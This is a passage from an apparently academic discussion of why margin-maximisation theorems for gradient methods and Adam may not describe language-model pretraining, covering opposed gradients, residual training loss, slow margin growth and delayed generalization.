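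This defence does not extend to language-model pretraining. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty et al., 2025) found that progress slows abruptly early in pretraining, when the gradients of different examples become systematically opposed, so that improving the loss on some examples worsens it on others. Opposed gradients make the mean gradient small while the individual gradients stay large, which the growth condition rules out.

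A language model may not reach zero training loss even after several passes over a small corpus. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.3 billion parameters still had a training loss of 1.86 after 20 passes, by which point its step size had fallen to zero. Gronich and Vardi cite Adam's use in language models as a reason to study it, but their theorems describe a phase of training that ordinary pretraining does not reach.

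Even where the loss approaches zero, margins may grow too slowly to matter. For linear classifiers, the error in direction shrinks like 1/log t, where t is training time, a rate that *Improving Generalization and Convergence by Enhancing Implicit Regularization* (2024) calls "extremely slow". Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on MNIST for 10,000 passes with a constant step size and reached a normalised margin of only about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the loss dropped below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far smaller than any positive number that 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can represent.

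Faster methods answer only part of this objection. Some algorithms for linear classifiers approach the largest margin exponentially fast. The adaptive step sizes in *Minimax Optimal Convergence of Gradient Descent in Logistic Regression* make the loss small quickly, but a small loss does not guarantee a margin close to the largest. Gronich and Vardi find that Adam's loss eventually falls exponentially with a constant step size. At the common setting β₂ = 0.999, it shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps. But when networks of three or more layers are trained this way, no fixed norm describes the final direction.

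*Position* (2026) defends the margin theorems because they yield testable predictions, for example that normalised margins keep growing after training error reaches zero. Lyu and Li observed this growth even in networks with biases, which their theorem does not cover. Slow changes in the weights' direction can also affect predictions. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) describes a linear classifier with a bias term, which fits its training data long before it correctly classifies new points near the boundary. The delay can be very long because the weights grow only logarithmically, but it is short when the new points lie far from the boundary.
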